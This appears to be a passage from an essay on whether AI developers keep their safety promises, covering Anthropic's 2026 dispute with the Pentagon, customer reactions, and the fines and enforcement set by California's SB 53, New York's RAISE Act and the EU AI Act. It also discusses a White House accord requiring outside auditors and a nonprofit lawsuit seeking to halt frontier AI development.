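More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

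These customers were afraid of losing the government's business and were not judging whether Anthropic kept its promises. When one powerful partner excludes a company, many others who have no complaint of their own can therefore do the same, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

Anthropic told the court that if the full ban stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". It had a reason to stress its losses, since it was asking the court for protection. But its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the ban. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million under the agreement, that would have been only about 1.2 per cent of what Anthropic earned from July to September.

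But the growth does not show how much the full penalty would have cost, because Lin suspended most of it on 26 March. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk explains that from then on, Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Hegseth had told him on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Unlike Clara, who needed Ben, the Pentagon could find another supplier.

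A group of employees from Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court, speaking for themselves rather than their employers. Industry groups also backed Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticised the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Staff at the other companies may have admired Anthropic's stand, while their employers had a business opportunity and a warning about the consequences of refusing.

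### What a single case can show

The Pentagon dispute shows that a partner may punish a developer for keeping a safety limit. What a developer foresaw is usually the hardest thing to establish, but there is little doubt here, because Hegseth told Amodei three days in advance what would happen. Although Anthropic may have misjudged how far the government would go or how the courts would respond, it knew it would probably lose its largest public customer.

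None of this refutes Hobbes's reply, which is about people who break covenants and doesn't claim that keeping one's word will please everybody. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the reply to reassure AI developers, since a company may have one partner who will leave if it drops a limit and another who will leave if it doesn't. A company that fears exclusion then has reason to side with whichever partner can do it more damage.

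One case cannot show how often this happens. Two courts studied much the same events and disagreed about whether the government was punishing the refusal or the criticism. If it was punishing the criticism, a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract.

The case also does not show that Anthropic keeps promises in general. In the same week, it gave up its pause commitment, which could have stopped it from training or selling its main product. The two military limits it kept closed off only a small part of its sales. A company that only compared costs might well have made both decisions, but so might one that thought the pause commitment was badly designed and the military limits were a matter of principle. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see what Anthropic did when a limit it called a principle threatened most of its income.

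The timing also makes everyone else's reaction harder to interpret. Customers who stayed with Anthropic that spring may not have minded the weaker safety policy, or they may have disliked it but admired the company for standing up to the Pentagon. The government had never relied on the pause commitment, and Michael did not cite its removal as a reason for the designation.

### Laws that make companies follow their frameworks

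Hobbes did not expect fear of losing allies to make most people keep their promises. He writes in chapter 15 that a government has to make them do so by threatening a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". Three sets of rules now penalize developers for breaking the kinds of promises they once made voluntarily: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models.

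| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same group | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation |
| Main violations | Not publishing a framework, not following it, not reporting a serious incident, or making a materially false statement about risk | Similar failures to publish, follow and report | Not assessing and reducing systemic risks, not reporting serious incidents, not securing the model, or withholding information from the regulator |
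| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The two state laws largely let companies decide what to promise. California requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the developer assesses catastrophic risk and protects its model weights, but the developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them. If a change is material, the developer must publish the revised framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

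SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their safety promises but lets them change those promises. Under the law, Anthropic could have dropped its pause commitment as long as it explained the change. A promise that appears only in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and not in the separate framework it uses to comply with SB 53, may have no legal force.

European law depends less on the company's wording. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, even if they change their own policies. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that describes how to comply, including by writing a safety framework and giving it to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act. However, "reduce" can mean many things, so the Commission may find it harder to prove a violation of the Act than to prove that a company broke a promise to run a particular test by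 a particular date.

California's law also makes secret breaches riskier. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, and the largest developers must give them a way to do so anonymously. A company that skips a test and then claims to have followed its framework may have committed two violations, one by skipping the test and another by making a false statement.

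In the February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's coding model, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 as well as its own framework. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before the law took effect, that answer would have mattered only to OpenAI's reputation. Now a court, rather than OpenAI alone, could decide what the framework means. But only the attorney general, not the Midas Project, can sue for the penalty.

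### Whether the fines are large enough

Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 averaged about $184 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in the amount of California's maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes, and of New York's highest fine in about 23 minutes.

The maximum European fine is much larger. If Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the quarter before, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and a 3 per cent fine would be about $1.5 billion, or roughly eight days of revenue.

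Revenue is only a rough guide, since Hobbes's test compares the punishment with what the company gains from the breach. Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size skips a required test and releases a model a week early, raising its revenue that week by 5 per cent, or about $65 million. If running the model costs half of that, the company gains about $32 million from the breach.

- Under California's law, one violation costs at most $1 million. Even if the developer is certain to pay, it comes out $31 million ahead. The attorney general would have to prove more than 30 separate violations to cancel the gain.
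- Under the European rules, the developer would lose by the breach if it had more than about a 2 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine. A regulator would rarely impose the maximum for one skipped test, so the real threshold is higher.

In chapter 28, Hobbes says that a penalty smaller than the benefit of the crime is the crime's "price" rather than its punishment. On these numbers, California charges developers a fairly low price for breaking their frameworks. The European fine could be a punishment if the Commission is willing to impose it.

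The fine may be the smallest part of the developer's losses, however. A court's finding lets everyone know that the company broke its word, much as the medieval judge's records did in the model by Milgrom and colleagues, and customers who could not have judged a safety test themselves can understand a verdict. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company that earns most of its money from its newest models, even a few weeks under such an order could cost more than the fine.

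Still, American governments threatened very different penalties in the two cases. Anthropic estimated that a full federal ban for its refusal to drop two safety limits would have cost it billions of dollars. A developer that breaks its safety framework in California faces a fine at least a thousand times smaller. A company that considered only these penalties would worry more about displeasing the Pentagon than about misleading the public.

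### The White House accord

In February 2026, President Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against the company, he signed the White House accord with Anthropic and five other companies.

According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the unveiling. The accord is voluntary, and at first it had no dates.

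Representatives of six technology companies agreed to some safety commitments on 3 December, at a meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

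This promise is better than most earlier ones because it has a deadline and an identifiable promisee. The deadline makes it easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year, just as a deadline made it easy to identify the missing Seoul frameworks as breaches. It will be much harder to tell whether an auditor is independent, sees what matters and can make the company act on what it finds.

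Five of the six signatories, all but Nvidia, are developers whose weakened pledges appear in the audits. The White House accepted new promises from them anyway. As in the rivals' talks about testing, there was little to gain by excluding the least reliable developers. But a careful promisee would have asked them for more security than a signature, and outside auditors are a step toward that.

The lack of a penalty clause also matters less when the promise is made to a government. The US government can cancel contracts, and in June it made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its best models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. The companies therefore have good reason to hire their auditors on time.

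But this pressure depends on what officials want at the moment. They could use it to enforce the accord, or they could extend the deadline without asking anyone, as anyone who has been promised something may. In February, they used it to try to remove a safety limit. Under a law with a modest fine, a developer at least knows in advance which conduct will be penalized.

### A lawsuit on the public's behalf

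The public has no role in the accord and cannot collect the fines under SB 53. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits instead sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

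The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The public, like Hobbes's stranger, has no covenant whose breach it could complain of, but the nonprofits avoid this problem by arguing that the companies' conduct is unlawful regardless of what the companies promised.

Under the state's main unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must also show that it has already lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main complaint is about a future catastrophe. A court may also hesitate to stop an entire industry that legislators have chosen to regulate with published frameworks and fines. If the suit succeeded, it would bind all five companies at once, so none could say it had to continue because the other four would.
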